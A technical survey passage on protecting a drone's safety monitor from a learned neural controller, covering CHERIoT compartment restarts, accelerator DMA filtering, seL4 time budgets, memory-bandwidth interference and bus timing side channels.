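Amar and colleagues tested how a small internet-connected device recovers when one compartment crashes. The device ran on an FPGA at 33 MHz and had 13 compartments, including ones for internet software, encryption and a JavaScript interpreter. They added a flaw to the internet software and crashed it with a malformed message. The compartment restarted in 0.27 seconds, and the application took another 12 seconds to reconnect to its server, mostly because of the encryption.

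At PX4's rate of 650 control cycles a second, a 0.27-second restart would last about 175 cycles, and the fallback controller would have to fly the drone during that time. A learned component might restart faster because it has no connections to rebuild. But a network like RAPTOR, which infers the drone's behaviour from recent motion, would lose its memory of that motion, so the monitor should not return control to it straight away.

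An attacker who can trigger the fault repeatedly can keep the compartment restarting forever, which Amar and colleagues regard as a weakness of restarts in general. A sensible rule for a drone would be to stay with the fallback controller after a few failures. The error handler can also contain bugs. If it resets only some of the variables, the network might run with inconsistent data.

### Processor time and memory

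The basic system uses 25.9 KB of code and 3.7 KB of data. Each additional compartment adds about 83 bytes, compared with 164 for a process in Tock. The number of compartments has no fixed limit, while an MPU is limited to eight or sixteen regions. The 13-compartment device used 243 KB in total and kept the processor busy 46.5% of the time on average.

Capabilities slow down all software, including the network's arithmetic. On CoreMark, a common processor benchmark, the small CHERIoT-Ibex core was 20.65% slower than the same kind of core without capabilities. Its connection to memory is so narrow that loading a pointer takes two reads instead of one. Amar and colleagues measured a slowdown of only 5.73% in 2023 on Flute, a larger core with a wider connection.

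An empty call between compartments takes 209 cycles, against 6 for an ordinary function call. Erasing the stack adds to this, and a call that uses 256 bytes of stack takes 452 cycles. Suppose the learned component makes one such call to the monitor in each of PX4's 650 control cycles:

- Processor cycles per second: 650 × 452 = 293,800.
- Share of a 33 MHz processor: 293,800 ÷ 33,000,000 ≈ 0.9%.

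The network itself would need much more processor time. PX4's inference takes 93.4 microseconds at 460 MHz, or about 43,000 cycles. Running it 650 times a second would take about 28 million cycles per second, roughly 85% of the test board's processor capacity. Ibex also has no floating-point instructions, so the figure would be considerably higher unless the developers converted the network to integers. A manufactured chip can run faster than an FPGA, and in 2023 Amar and colleagues estimated a maximum of 330 MHz for the core.

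### Chip area compared with physical memory protection

Cheap microcontrollers leave little room for extra hardware. lowRISC, the non-profit company that maintains the original Ibex core, compared the two kinds of protection on it. Riedel, van der Maas and colleagues (2025), in *Area Comparison of CHERIoT and PMP in Ibex*, measured area in gate equivalents, the space that one simple logic gate occupies:

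| Core | Area (thousand gates) | Growth of the core | Growth of a whole chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibex alone | 57 | | |
| With 16 PMP regions | 81 | 42% | 0.6% |
| With CHERIoT | 90 | 57% | About 1% |

CHERIoT's core is 11% larger than the PMP version, mainly because its registers hold capabilities, which are twice as wide as ordinary pointers. The whole chip is 1% larger, including the extra bits in memory. That chip is OpenTitan Earl Grey, a security chip whose encryption units are much larger than its processor. On a simpler chip, the core would take up a larger share of the area, so the percentage increase for the whole chip would be higher. Even so, a chip with room for PMP probably has room for CHERIoT.

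### Thirty bugs in the processor

All of CHERIoT's guarantees rely on the processor checking capabilities correctly, and a firmware update cannot repair a flaw in its circuits. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor*, Ploix, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) compared the core's design with the official description of its instructions. They proved that the core sends memory exactly the reads and writes that the description prescribes, in the same order, and that it never gets stuck as long as memory responds in time.

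They found about 30 bugs in the process. Four of these broke the rule that software cannot widen its own authority. One was the same kind of mistake as the size errors in ExecuTorch. To check an access, the processor subtracted the width of the access from the capability's upper bound. With an upper bound of 0 and a width of 4 bytes, the result wrapped round to 4,294,967,292, and the processor could then allow accesses outside the capability's range. In another case, removing one permission from a capability left it with more permissions than before.

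The designers confirmed the bugs and had fixed many of them by the time the paper appeared. The core was still at an early stage when the work began, and ordinary testing would have found some of the bugs. Ploix and colleagues doubt that testing would have found many of the subtler ones, which appear only when several instructions interact.

The proof does not cover the results of multiplication and division, which neural networks use heavily. An error there would produce wrong commands but would not by itself let the learned component reach the monitor's memory. The proof also excludes debug mode, errors on the memory connection, and the switcher, allocator and scheduler, although Amar and colleagues reported in 2025 that verification of the software was under way.

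It does not cover timing either. Another research group found that an attacker could in principle learn a little about any word in memory by measuring how long certain operations take, though the attacker cannot change anything this way.

### First chips, and the missing inference runtime

For years, anyone who wanted to try CHERI needed a simulator, an FPGA or one of the few Morello boards. Ferraro, Bastoni and colleagues (2025) noted in *Enabling Security on the Edge* that Morello was available only on request. They used it to isolate network software because they had few alternatives, even though it is far more powerful than a typical microcontroller.

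CHERIoT's designers declared the instruction set stable in November 2025, according to CHERIoT (2025). The first chip, SCI Semiconductor's ICENI, followed in March 2026 and uses the Ibex core. The announcement, CHERIoT's *ICENI on a development board* (2026), showed a chip from the first batch, and its author discloses being a co-founder of SCI. The company had planned to begin mass production during 2026.

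A faster core would suit neural networks better. Chisnall (2026), in *CHERIoT-Kudu*, presented one that runs the same software as Ibex and can start two instructions at once instead of one, but takes up more chip area. The next version of the instruction set should follow RISC-V's forthcoming CHERI standard, and the CHERI Alliance promises in *CHERIoT 1.0 Specification Released* that existing source code will still compile for it.

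The other gap is in software. Amar and colleagues ported programs including internet software, encryption libraries and a JavaScript interpreter to CHERIoT, but not an inference runtime. Their experience suggests that porting one is feasible. An encryption library of about 30,000 lines ran unchanged, and making it a restartable compartment took 624 additional lines. The internet software, at 25,000 lines, needed 1,700.

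An inference runtime might need more changes. Code that stores an address as an integer and later turns it back into a pointer fails on CHERIoT, because the integer has no validity tag. Adding an offset to the tensor arena's capability still works because the result keeps its tag. Arithmetic routines hand-written for Arm processors would need RISC-V versions, and the memory planner would need new code to narrow the capability for each tensor.

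Larger machine learning software is less ready for CHERI. Faily followed 15 teams that spent up to a year moving defence-related programs to Morello, including a smart camera and parts of a drone's flight control software. One team could not install a Python package because it depended on NumPy and SciPy, two widely used numerical libraries that nobody had yet adapted to CheriBSD. A small C++ runtime such as TensorFlow Lite Micro would avoid that obstacle.

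## Neural accelerators and DMA: memory traffic the processor's protection does not check

A neural accelerator is a circuit that does a neural network's arithmetic faster, or with less energy, than the processor core can. It uses direct memory access (DMA) to read and write memory over the chip's bus without going through the core. The memory protection unit (MPU), the memory management unit (MMU) and CHERI's capability checks are part of the core and check only the core's accesses. If software gives the accelerator a wrong buffer address, the accelerator can overwrite the safety monitor even when every MPU region is correct. To prevent this, engineers can check the addresses in software first, put a filter between the accelerator and the memory, or give the monitor its own core and memory.

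The same gap exists for any device that starts its own transfers, such as a camera interface or a radio. The IOPMP Task Group, which is writing a RISC-V standard for filtering this traffic, warns that without such filtering a hacked operating system could use DMA to access anything. DMA is also one of the gaps in seL4's proofs.

### How the Ethos-U runs a network

The Ethos-U55 is an accelerator that Arm designed to work beside a small processor such as a Cortex-M. It handles 8-bit and 16-bit integers, so a developer would first have to convert a network like PX4's, which uses 4-byte numbers. Arm (2021), in the accelerator's technical reference manual, describes how it runs a model with TensorFlow Lite Micro:

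1. Before the device ships, a compiler turns the model into a command stream, a list of operations for the accelerator. The commands give the positions of working data as offsets, not as full addresses.
2. On the device, TensorFlow Lite Micro reads the model and passes the command stream to a driver.
3. The driver writes the stream's address and the buffers' base addresses into the accelerator's registers and starts it.
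4. The accelerator fetches the commands, weights and inputs by DMA. It adds each offset to a base address to find the data, and writes intermediate values and results back to memory.
5. When it finishes, it sends the processor an interrupt.

The function that starts an inference in Arm's open-source driver, hosted by ML Platform, takes the command data and a list of base addresses and sizes.

The accelerator has one read-write port and one read-only port to the bus. Zephyr Project's *TensorFlow Lite for Microcontrollers on Arm Ethos-U55, U65, and U85 NPUs* describes a sample Zephyr application that, by default, keeps the commands and weights in external memory and the working data in on-chip memory. On the U55, the accelerator reaches external memory through the read-only port, so only the read-write port endangers the monitor's integrity. That port connects to the on-chip memory, where a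 microcontroller would normally also keep the monitor's variables.

### What the accelerator's accesses reveal about their origin

Each access the accelerator makes carries a security label (secure or non-secure, in TrustZone's terms) and a privilege label. Software sets both when it resets the accelerator and cannot choose a level above its own. An unprivileged task therefore cannot make the accelerator issue privileged accesses. After a hard reset, two input signals set the labels, and a low signal on one of them makes the accelerator secure.

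The chip's start-up software may need to lower that level. Nordic Semiconductor's *Corstone SSE-300 with Ethos-U55/U65 Example Subsystem for Arm Ecosystem FVP* gives an example configuration with a non-secure, unprivileged accelerator. The Linux driver for the larger Ethos-U65 and U85 also requests the non-secure level (Herring, 2025, in *accel*). If the accelerator stays secure, the driver prints a warning and continues.

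The labels do not identify the task that requested the work. If the learned component and the monitor are both unprivileged, non-secure processes, the accelerator's writes to the tensor arena and to the monitor's tilt limit carry the same labels. A filter that checks only labels would allow both writes.

If the monitor were in the secure part of the chip, a filter could use the labels to block all non-secure accesses to the monitor's memory, including those from the accelerator. The filter would no longer block the accelerator if secure software ran its driver and left it at the secure level.

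### A base address 16 bytes too high

Suppose the learned component runs in an unprivileged process, and the MPU lets it write only to its 50-kilobyte tensor arena. The monitor's tilt limit comes directly after the arena, as in the CHERI example, and the other numbers are again invented:

- Tensor arena: addresses 128,000 to 179,199.
- Tilt limit, a 4-byte integer: addresses 179,200 to 179,203.
- Offset of the four motor commands, one byte each: 51,184.
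- Their correct address: 128,000 + 51,184 = 179,184.
- Their address if the base is 16 bytes too high: 128,016 + 51,184 = 179,200.

A mistake in the inference runtime produces the base address 128,016. The learned component passes it to the driver, which has access to the accelerator's registers and copies the address into one of them. Every memory access so far has stayed within the MPU's regions, because passing an address to a driver does not access the memory at that address.

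The accelerator then runs the network and writes the motor commands to 179,200. If all four bytes are 100, the monitor reads them as a tilt limit of 1,684,300,900 degrees. The accelerator reports that it has finished, and the monitor keeps running on schedule but never switches to the fallback controller.

The MPU would have blocked the learned component from writing to address 179,200 itself, but it did not check the same write when the accelerator made it on the component's behalf. A CHERI core would not prevent this write either, because the accelerator's register holds a plain number without bounds. However, the driver on a CHERI chip could ask for a capability instead of an address and check the request against the capability's bounds.

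The driver could have rejected the address, or a filter could have blocked the write, either between the accelerator and the bus or at the memory.

### Checking the command stream in the driver

Arm states in the U55's manual that the accelerator relies on trusted host software, and that the system's designer must protect the memory from tampering.

A driver needs to check more than the base address, since a correct base with a wrong offset could reach the same tilt limit. The command stream can also contain commands that copy data directly from one place in memory to another. The driver therefore has to work out the range of addresses every command accesses.

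Herring's Linux driver does this because the accelerators it supports have no MMU and no bounds on their memory regions. An application refers to its buffers by handles instead of addresses, so it cannot supply the wrong base in the example. The driver copies the command stream into a buffer that the application cannot map. During copying, it checks the commands and records how far they reach into each region, and it rejects the job if they reach past the end of that region's buffer. The copy prevents the application from changing the commands after the check, as it does for motor commands in shared memory.

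In the example, the last command reaches 51,184 + 4 = 51,188 bytes into the 51,200-byte arena, so it passes. An offset of 51,200 would reach 51,204 bytes and fail.

This checking code becomes part of the trusted computing base, and it has had bugs. In May 2026, Herring (2026) added, in *[PATCH] accel*, a missing check on the accelerator's on-chip scratch memory. The driver had not compared the commands with the memory's real size, and a malicious program could misstate the size it needed. Later that month, Bilal (2026) reported in *[PATCH] accel/ethosu* that the checking code could write past the end of a kernel buffer. Bilal also asked whether commands could use some additional weight buffers without a size check. An attacker who controls the inference runtime could look for such gaps, although an accidental error is less likely to hit one.

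Proof could eventually give stronger assurance. In the 2025 seL4 Summit abstracts (seL4, 2025), Stewart describes a verified driver for a simple DMA device on Zynq, the chip family Nesti and colleagues used for their pendulum and rover. The proof covers the driver and the device together. A neural accelerator would be harder to verify because it follows a long list of commands instead of making one requested copy.

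A flight controller with one fixed network could avoid most of the checking. The engineer could keep the command stream in read-only storage, verify it before the device ships, and build the buffer addresses into the driver. The learned component could then start an inference but not choose where the results go. This would be less convenient for a system like RAPTOR, whose users load new networks without replacing the firmware.

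### Filters outside the core

A hardware filter can catch a bad access that the driver missed. Arm's example for the U55 puts a security controller on each accelerator port. The controller checks each transfer's security and privilege labels against a table, then allows or blocks the transfer.

Larger chips often have an input-output MMU (IOMMU), which translates and checks a device's addresses page by page. According to RISC-V International, the IOMMU on RISC-V chips uses the same page table formats as the processor's MMU, and a device's accesses can carry a process number. The IOMMU can therefore give an accelerator different permissions for different programs, which is not possible with the labels on the Ethos-U's accesses.

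However, an IOMMU sets permissions for whole pages. With 4,096-byte pages, the page that holds the end of the example's arena runs from 176,128 to 180,223 and also contains the tilt limit at 179,200. The IOMMU would allow the bad write unless the engineer kept the monitor's data off that page.

The RISC-V IOPMP checks memory accesses from devices, much as an MPU checks those from the processor. In an early draft, *IOPMP Arch Proposal 0.5.1*, every access carries a number identifying the device that made it. The IOPMP looks up which groups of memory regions that device may use and checks the address against them. An accelerator that serves two programs would normally use one number for both, so trusted software would have to change the rules between jobs.

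According to RISC-V International's *RISC-V Vote Status*, members of the organization's technical steering committee voted 22 to 1 in July 2026 to extend the group's work on the standard by a year. Manufacturers already offer versions of the filter. Lattice Semiconductor's *RISC-V AXI4 I/O Physical Memory Protection (IOPMP) IP Core* describes one with up to four entries, for use in programmable chips. Four entries would cover one network's commands, weights and tensor arena, with one left over.

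Tan and colleagues point out that Arm's Cortex-M design has no IOMMU or equivalent. Some chip manufacturers add their own, but Tan and colleagues found such units only in some of the latest chips. On some of NXP's i.MX RT chips, a resource domain controller assigns devices and memory to domains and restricts access between them. According to *Resource isolation framework security controller (RIFSC)*, STMicroelectronics' STM32N6, a microcontroller with a neural accelerator, has a controller that can attach security and privilege labels and a compartment number to a device's accesses. A filter could use that number to separate the accelerator from other unprivileged, non-secure devices.

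Texas Instruments' *Implementing Mixed Criticality* (2022) says that the firewalls in the company's Jacinto 7 chips for cars check the address and attributes of each incoming access, such as whether it is a read or a write. An engineer can configure them to block less critical parts of the chip from accessing a safety-critical core, its memory and its devices. A firewall at the monitor's memory can also stop a camera interface or a DMA engine that the engineer forgot to restrict, which a filter at the accelerator cannot do.

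Trusted software must configure all these filters correctly. If the learned component's operating system can change a filter's rules, an attacker who takes over that system can open the filter and then use the accelerator. The smallest region a filter can protect also varies by chip, so the engineer has to check it before putting the monitor's data next to a tensor arena.

### CapChecker: capability checks for an unmodified accelerator

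Cheng, Markettos and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive CHERI Compartmentalization for Heterogeneous Accelerators*, extended CHERI's checks to accelerators that know nothing about capabilities. Their CapChecker is a circuit between the accelerator and the memory:

1. The processor gives the CapChecker a capability for each buffer the accelerator may use.
2. The CapChecker stores these capabilities in a table that the accelerator cannot access.
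3. When the accelerator reads or writes, the CapChecker finds the matching capability and checks its bounds and permissions.
4. It passes on a permitted access. Otherwise, it blocks the access and sets a flag for the processor.

In the example, the capability for the arena would end at 179,200, and the CapChecker would block the write to the tilt limit. The driver would clear the job's buffers and report the error, and the monitor could switch to the fallback controller.

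The CapChecker also protects the capabilities that the processor keeps in memory, by ensuring that any accelerator write to a capability clears its validity tag. If an accelerator could overwrite part of a capability and leave the tag set, the learned component might receive a forged capability for the monitor's data.

Cheng and colleagues compared their design with the existing filters. They did not measure the IOMMU's or IOPMP's cost on the same hardware, so the last column only describes those two in general terms:

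| Filter | Smallest unit | Capacity | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOPMP | 1 byte | Often fewer than 20 regions | Each extra region adds considerable circuit area and power use |
| IOMMU | 4,096 bytes | Many pages, listed in memory | More area and delay than an IOPMP |
| CapChecker | 1 byte | 256 buffers in the prototype | 1.4% more running time on average, about 15% more area |

A 50-kilobyte arena takes 13 pages in an IOMMU, but an arena of any size takes only one entry in the CapChecker. The prototype's 256 entries used about 30,000 lookup tables, the basic building blocks of a programmable chip. The researchers estimate that fewer than 100 lookup tables would be enough for a very small machine learning accelerator, in a system of about 10,000.

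A short molecular simulation slowed down much more than the average. It took 5,020 cycles instead of 3,863, or 30% more, because setting up the checks takes a fixed amount of time, which was large compared with the work. The researchers consider this acceptable because most of their other tests ran for more than a million cycles. A flight controller's network is also a short job, and it runs hundreds of times a second, so an engineer should measure the overhead on that network instead of relying on the average. Reusing the same buffers and capabilities for every inference might avoid much of the set-up.

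How precisely the CapChecker protects each buffer depends on the accelerator. If the accelerator uses a separate connection for each buffer, the connection identifies which capability applies. If all accesses share one connection, the driver puts a buffer number in the top 8 bits of the address, and a badly wrong address could change that number. The accelerator might then write to the wrong buffer within the same job, but not to another job's memory. The Ethos-U55 sends all its writes through a single port, so it would probably get this weaker protection. That would still keep the monitor safe, as long as none of the job's buffers contained the monitor's data.

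The evidence covers 19 small programs, including matrix multiplication, sorting and a neural network training step, on automatically generated accelerators. Most of these accelerators overran their buffers on certain inputs, such as a loop count larger than the array. The researchers compared security by working out which errors from a list of known memory error types each filter would stop. They did not ask attackers to break the design. They assume that the driver and the operating system kernel are correct, and they exclude attacks that extract information from timing.

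*Towards Heterogeneous CHERI Compartmentalization* (Cheng, 2026) again addressed the malicious use of accelerators. *All-Caps!* (Stark, Markettos and Moore, 2026) proposed extending capabilities across an entire chip, because CHERI needs trusted hardware and not every device on a chip should be trusted.

### Partitioned accelerators for aircraft

An aircraft computer may need several accelerated functions with different levels of criticality. In *Reconfigurable Partitioned Hardware Acceleration for Safety-Critical Applications*, a presentation listed in seL4's 2025 abstracts, Janson of the German Aerospace Center described a way to manage these functions on chips that combine a processor with programmable logic. Designers can build accelerators as circuits in that logic and replace them later.

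The design uses two hypervisors. One is software that runs on the processor and extends Microkit, a framework for building systems on seL4. The other is a circuit in the programmable logic that manages the accelerators and loads new ones. Applications send acceleration requests to the software hypervisor, which passes them to the hardware hypervisor.

Such a system could switch from an object detector to a landing-site classifier in flight without reserving space for both. Reconfiguration could also break isolation in a new way, because a fault could replace the circuit that restricts an accelerator's memory accesses, or one the monitor needs. The hardware hypervisor would have to stay outside the area that applications can reconfigure.

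Janson planned to evaluate a demonstrator for performance and compliance with aviation safety standards. The abstract is evidence that aviation researchers consider the design worth building, but it reports no results on how well the isolation works.

### Giving the monitor its own core and memory

The monitor can also run on a separate core, with its own memory that the accelerator does not need to use. Jacinto 7 chips have an area for this, which Texas Instruments calls the microcontroller safety island. It has its own voltage supply, clock, reset and peripherals. The island can keep running if the main part of the chip crashes, freezes or needs a restart.

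An engineer could put the neural network, Linux and the accelerator in the main part, and the monitor and fallback controller on the island. The island would also have to control the motors and read the sensors the fallback controller needs. If the accelerator wrote to the wrong address within the main part's memory, it might corrupt Linux or the network's weights, but the fallback controller could still fly the aircraft.

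The separate memory alone does not guarantee this, because both parts are on the same chip. If the bus gives the accelerator a route to the island's memory, only a firewall can block a bad write there. The island's own software should therefore set the firewalls before the main part starts and prevent Linux from changing them.

The island has its own power supply and clock, which partly addresses Jagtap and colleagues' objection to putting a monitor on another core of the same chip. The island and the rest of the chip still share a piece of silicon and a circuit board, so overheating or a failure of the board's power input could stop both.

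The island also has to receive the network's commands and perhaps the positions of obstacles the network has detected. Texas Instruments provides fault-tolerant connections, called isolation gaskets, between the island and the resources it shares with the rest of the chip. These would not correct a wrong obstacle position, so the monitor needs at least one sensor it can read without the learned component. The monitor should also keep its code and data in the island's own memory, because it might have to wait for shared external memory while the accelerator fetches weights.

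## Shared processor time, caches and memory bandwidth

A safety monitor whose memory is intact still fails if it rejects a command after the motors have acted on it. The monitor may be late because another program is using the processor. On a chip with several cores, even a monitor with its own core may have to wait for data, because the cores share caches, buses and main memory. An operating system can limit delays from other programs by rationing processor time, but delays in fetching data are harder to control because the scheduler does not manage the shared memory hardware.

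### An urgent driver and an important control loop

Heiser illustrates the competition for processor time with a control loop and a network driver on the same core. The control loop runs every 20 milliseconds, takes several milliseconds each time, and must meet its deadline because a late motor command may cause a crash. The driver, which is unrelated to neural networks, handles packets from a communication link. It needs only microseconds at a time, but it has to interrupt the loop or it will lose packets, although a lost packet is usually tolerable.

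Most real-time operating systems run whichever ready program has the highest priority. If a control loop has higher priority than a network driver, packets wait for milliseconds and some get lost. If the driver has higher priority, a bug that traps it in an endless loop stops the control loop permanently. Lyons, McLeod and colleagues (2018), in *Scheduling-Context Capabilities*, attribute this problem to using one number for both how urgently a program needs the processor and how much harm its failure would do.

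A learned component can keep a safety monitor from running if it has higher priority. Suppose a neural flight controller produces a motor command every 5 milliseconds, while the monitor makes a longer prediction every 20. An engineer would normally give the controller higher priority because it runs more often. If a model file then sends the inference runtime into an endless loop, as one could in ExecuTorch, the monitor never runs again. A short monitor that runs more often than the network can avoid this problem by having the highest priority.

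### Budgets and periods in seL4

One version of seL4 gives each program a time budget and a period as well as a priority. The kernel lets the program run for at most its budget in each period, whatever its priority. When the budget runs out, the kernel stops the program until more time becomes available, and lower-priority programs can use the processor.

Suppose the neural controller normally needs 1 millisecond in every 5, and the engineer gives it a budget of 2. The monitor and the fallback controller together need up to 10 milliseconds in every 20 and have a lower priority. All these numbers are invented. If the neural controller enters an endless loop, the schedule looks like this:

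| Time (ms) | Program running | Monitor's work completed |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | Neural controller | 0 of 10 ms |
| 2–5 | Monitor | 3 ms |
| 5–7 | Neural controller | 3 ms |
| 7–10 | Monitor | 6 ms |
| 10–12 | Neural controller | 6 ms |
| 12–15 | Monitor | 9 ms |
| 15–17 | Neural controller | 9 ms |
| 17–18 | Monitor | 10 ms |

The monitor finishes at 18 milliseconds, 2 milliseconds before its deadline. It would have finished at 13 milliseconds if the neural controller had been healthy, and would never have finished if no budget had limited the controller's processor time. The budget allows the controller at most 4 × 2 = 8 milliseconds in every 20, leaving at least 12 for other work. An attacker who takes over the controller cannot raise this limit, because changing a budget requires a capability that the engineer can withhold.

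The limit applies to any stretch of 5 milliseconds. If it applied only to fixed periods, the neural controller could use one period's budget at the end of that period and the next budget immediately after, running for 4 milliseconds in a row. The kernel prevents this by returning used time 5 milliseconds after the program starts running. For example, a program that starts at time 0 and uses 2 milliseconds gets them back at 5 milliseconds.

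This bookkeeping can cut the monitor's running time short. According to the seL4 Foundation's *MCS Extensions*, the kernel by default keeps only two such records for each program. A program interrupted more than twice loses the rest of its budget until the next period. The monitor in the table is interrupted three times, so with a limited budget and the default setting it could lose its last millisecond of work and miss the deadline. The engineer can reserve space for more records or set the monitor's budget equal to its period. The second option removes the limit but requires trust that the monitor will not run too long.

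The programs' total share of processor time does not always show whether they will meet their deadlines. The neural controller's 40% and the monitor's 50% fit together partly because one period, 20, is a multiple of the other, 5. For arbitrary periods, Lyons and colleagues give a limit of about 69% of the processor's time. If total use stays below that limit and more frequent programs have higher priorities, every program is certain to meet its deadline.

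Very short periods also waste processor time on switching between programs. In an example from the seL4 Foundation, a driver may use 3 microseconds in every 10, and a controller needs 3 milliseconds in every 5, so together they use at most 90% of the processor. But Lyons and colleagues measured 2,778 cycles, or 2.8 microseconds, for waking a higher-priority program and switching to it on a 1 GHz Arm processor. Switching to the driver and back every 10 microseconds could therefore take about half of that processor's time. With periods of a few milliseconds, as in the table, the switching time is negligible.

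A simpler alternative is a timetable that gives each program fixed time slots. It isolates programs well, but each slot must be long enough for its program's worst-case running time, and other programs cannot use any time left over. An urgent program also has to wait for its slot.

### When a budget runs out

seL4 can notify a handler when a program exhausts its budget. The handler might switch to the fallback controller, restart the neural controller, or grant extra time. Lyons and colleagues measured four such responses, and each took less than 25 microseconds on the Arm processor, even when the handler's data was not in the cache. Their figures exclude the time a component then needs to finish or repeat its work.

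The handler matters most when the monitor and the neural controller use the same service, such as one that stores the drone's position. On seL4, the service can run on the budget of whichever program called it. If the neural controller's budget runs out during a request, the service stops and the monitor has to wait for it. The handler can cancel the request and free the service, which limits the monitor's wait to the neural controller's budget plus cleanup time.

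Lyons and colleagues also tested whether budgets contain a runaway program. On one core of an Intel Haswell desktop computer, they ran a high-priority Linux virtual machine with a program that used all the processor time it could get. A lower-priority program had to answer 10,000 network packets a second. They gave Linux a period of 10 milliseconds and raised its budget in steps from 1 to 10 milliseconds. The longest packet delay closely followed the budget up to 9 milliseconds. At 10 milliseconds, Linux could occupy the processor continuously, and the delays became far longer.

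### DeepPicar: a neural network slowed by other programs

A processor-time budget limits how long a program runs on a core, but not how much memory traffic it causes while it runs. A learned component on another core can therefore slow the monitor without taking any of the monitor's processor time.

Each core usually has a small private cache, which holds recently used data so that the core doesn't have to fetch it again. Several cores may share a larger second cache, and all cores share main memory. When one core sends many requests to memory, the others have to wait. It may also push their data out of the shared cache, so that they have to read from main memory more often.

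*DeepPicar* (Bechtel, McEllhiney and colleagues, 2017) measured the effect of sharing these resources on a toy car that cost about $70 to build. A neural network with about 250,000 parameters turned each camera image into a steering angle. It had the same architecture as one NVIDIA had used to steer a real car. The network ran on a Raspberry Pi 3, a small computer with four Cortex-A53 cores, 512 kilobytes of shared cache and 1 gigabyte of memory.

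When the network ran alone on the computer and used all four cores, a control cycle took 22.9 milliseconds on average, and the longest of 1,000 cycles took only 23.7. On one core, the average was 46.3 milliseconds.

The researchers then kept the network on one core while up to three programs on other cores did nothing but read or write large blocks of memory. Programs that read made the network up to 1.6 times slower, and programs that wrote made it up to 11.6 times slower. At the largest slowdown, a cycle of 46.3 milliseconds would take about 540 milliseconds, and a car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour would cover 7.5 metres per cycle instead of 0.6.

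The slowdown was smaller on more expensive boards. On NVIDIA's Jetson TX2, the network ran on a graphics processor (GPU) that no other program used, but memory traffic from the ordinary cores still slowed the network by a factor of 2.3 because the GPU and the cores share the same memory.

### Cache partitioning and bandwidth limits

Bechtel and colleagues tried two remedies on the Raspberry Pi. The first was cache partitioning, which reserves part of the shared cache for each program. Certain bits of a memory address determine where in the cache the data can go, so an operating system can choose each program's memory pages to keep its data in a separate part of the cache. This technique is called page colouring.

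Partitioning the cache gave the network little protection. Programs that read memory slowed the network slightly less than before, but the worst slowdown from programs that wrote to memory increased. The network had hardly benefited from the shared cache in the first place, as it ran almost as fast with a quarter of the cache as with all of it. One likely reason is that its 250,000 parameters of 4 bytes each take up 1 megabyte, twice the size of the cache, so each run has to fetch most of them from main memory anyway.

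The second remedy, bandwidth regulation, worked much better. A Linux module called MemGuard gives each core a budget of memory accesses for each millisecond. The processor counts the accesses, and a core that exceeds its budget idles until the next millisecond begins. When the researchers used MemGuard to restrict the other programs, the network recovered most of its speed. The network ran faster as they tightened the limits on programs that wrote to memory.

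The network needed about 400 megabytes per second and became noticeably slower below 300. To protect a monitor from this network, an engineer could therefore limit the network's core to 400 megabytes per second with almost no loss of speed.

MemGuard checks only once per millisecond, so a core can still use its whole allowance in a short burst and delay a monitor that runs at that moment. It is also part of the Linux kernel, so an attacker who takes over the Linux system running the network could switch it off. To prevent this, a hypervisor would have to enforce the limit from outside Linux. MemGuard works by idling a processor core, so it cannot restrict an accelerator that reads memory by itself. Restricting an accelerator requires a regulator on the bus, or a driver that gives it work in small pieces.

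### A neural network that slows its monitor

In the DeepPicar experiments, memory traffic from other programs slowed the neural network. If the network caused the traffic instead, the safety monitor would have to wait for memory in the same way, but the slowdown would be different.

An ordinary network causes less interference than the programs that slowed DeepPicar's network by a factor of 11.6. It mostly reads its weights, and on the Raspberry Pi reading caused much less slowdown than writing. When Bechtel and colleagues ran four copies of the network at once, one on each core, each copy became only about 24% slower. But an attacker who controls the learned component's core can run the program that writes continuously, so a design that has to withstand attacks should assume the larger slowdown.

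Interference from other programs also affects the monitor differently from DeepPicar's network. If the monitor's code and data fit into its core's private cache, it rarely needs main memory. Cache partitioning did not help DeepPicar's network, but it may help a small monitor by preventing other programs from pushing its data out of the shared cache between runs.

How much slowdown a monitor can tolerate depends on its spare time. The pendulum's monitor has so much that even an 11.6-fold slowdown should not make it late. The monitor in the worked schedule has much less, because it needs 10 of the 12 milliseconds left by the neural controller. If three networks on other cores slowed it by 24%, it would need 12.4 milliseconds and miss its deadline, even though every program had kept within its budget.

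### Newer measurements, with and without a GPU

*A Hardware-Partitioned micro-ROS Mini-Vehicle for Operator-Supervised Neural Driving* (2026) still treats DeepPicar as the reference study for neural networks on cheap hardware. It contrasts DeepPicar's artificial workloads with measurements taken while its own car was driving. That car carries two microcontrollers, and the neural network runs on a separate computer off the car. The network therefore cannot slow the car's own software through shared memory, but every image and command has to travel over a link, which adds delay.

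Some networks are so small that they barely compete for processor time. *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (2026) reports tests of neural controllers on a 128 MHz Cortex-M33 microcontroller. Each controller ran as a separate thread on the Zephyr operating system. Average inference times ranged from 10 to 259 microseconds, at most 2.5% of the time available. These averages cover 1,000 runs, and worst-case times could be longer.

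Accelerators add another source of memory traffic. *Ripple* (2026) describes experiments on NVIDIA's GB10, a chip whose processor cores and GPU share a memory with a nominal bandwidth of 273 gigabytes per second. When the cores read memory sequentially while a language model ran on the GPU, the combined traffic reached about 257 gigabytes per second, or 94% of the nominal limit. When the cores copied data instead, which involves writing as well as reading, the total was only about 190 gigabytes per second.

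To find the cause of the delays, the researchers also ran a calculation that did not use memory. It kept its normal speed while the GPU was busy, so the cores themselves had not slowed down. Each memory request took longer, but the number of cache misses did not increase. Cache partitioning would not solve this problem because it can only prevent cache misses.

The same experiments support the idea that small programs are slowed less. With the GPU idle, each obstacle-mapping job moved about 1.1 gigabytes, whereas a control job moved about 2 megabytes. A monitor that resembles the control job would make far fewer memory requests that could be delayed in the queue. The GB10 is much larger than a flight controller's chip, so its figures cannot predict the delay on a microcontroller with an Ethos-U accelerator. An engineer would have to measure the delay on the actual chip, with the accelerator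 and every other device that uses the memory running at full load.

### BUSted: reading secrets from delays

Delays can also leak information. In the BUSted attack, an attacker uses the other devices on a microcontroller to spy on a program. Tan and colleagues explain that when the processor core and a DMA device request the same memory at the same time, one of them has to wait. By timing these delays, the attacker can work out when the program used the memory, and from that infer something about its data. The attack worked on a Cortex-M33 despite its memory protection unit (MPU) and TrustZone, because the attacker never accessed the protected memory. It needs neither a cache nor a second core. *MCU-Wide Timing Side Channels and Their Detection* (2023) calls it the first comprehensive attack of this kind.

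Like a stray read, BUSted leaves the monitor's integrity intact. An attacker who learned the tilt limit could keep the drone just below it, but a good monitor should keep the drone safe at that angle too. A stolen key for authenticating commands would be more dangerous, because the drone would accept the attacker's commands as genuine.

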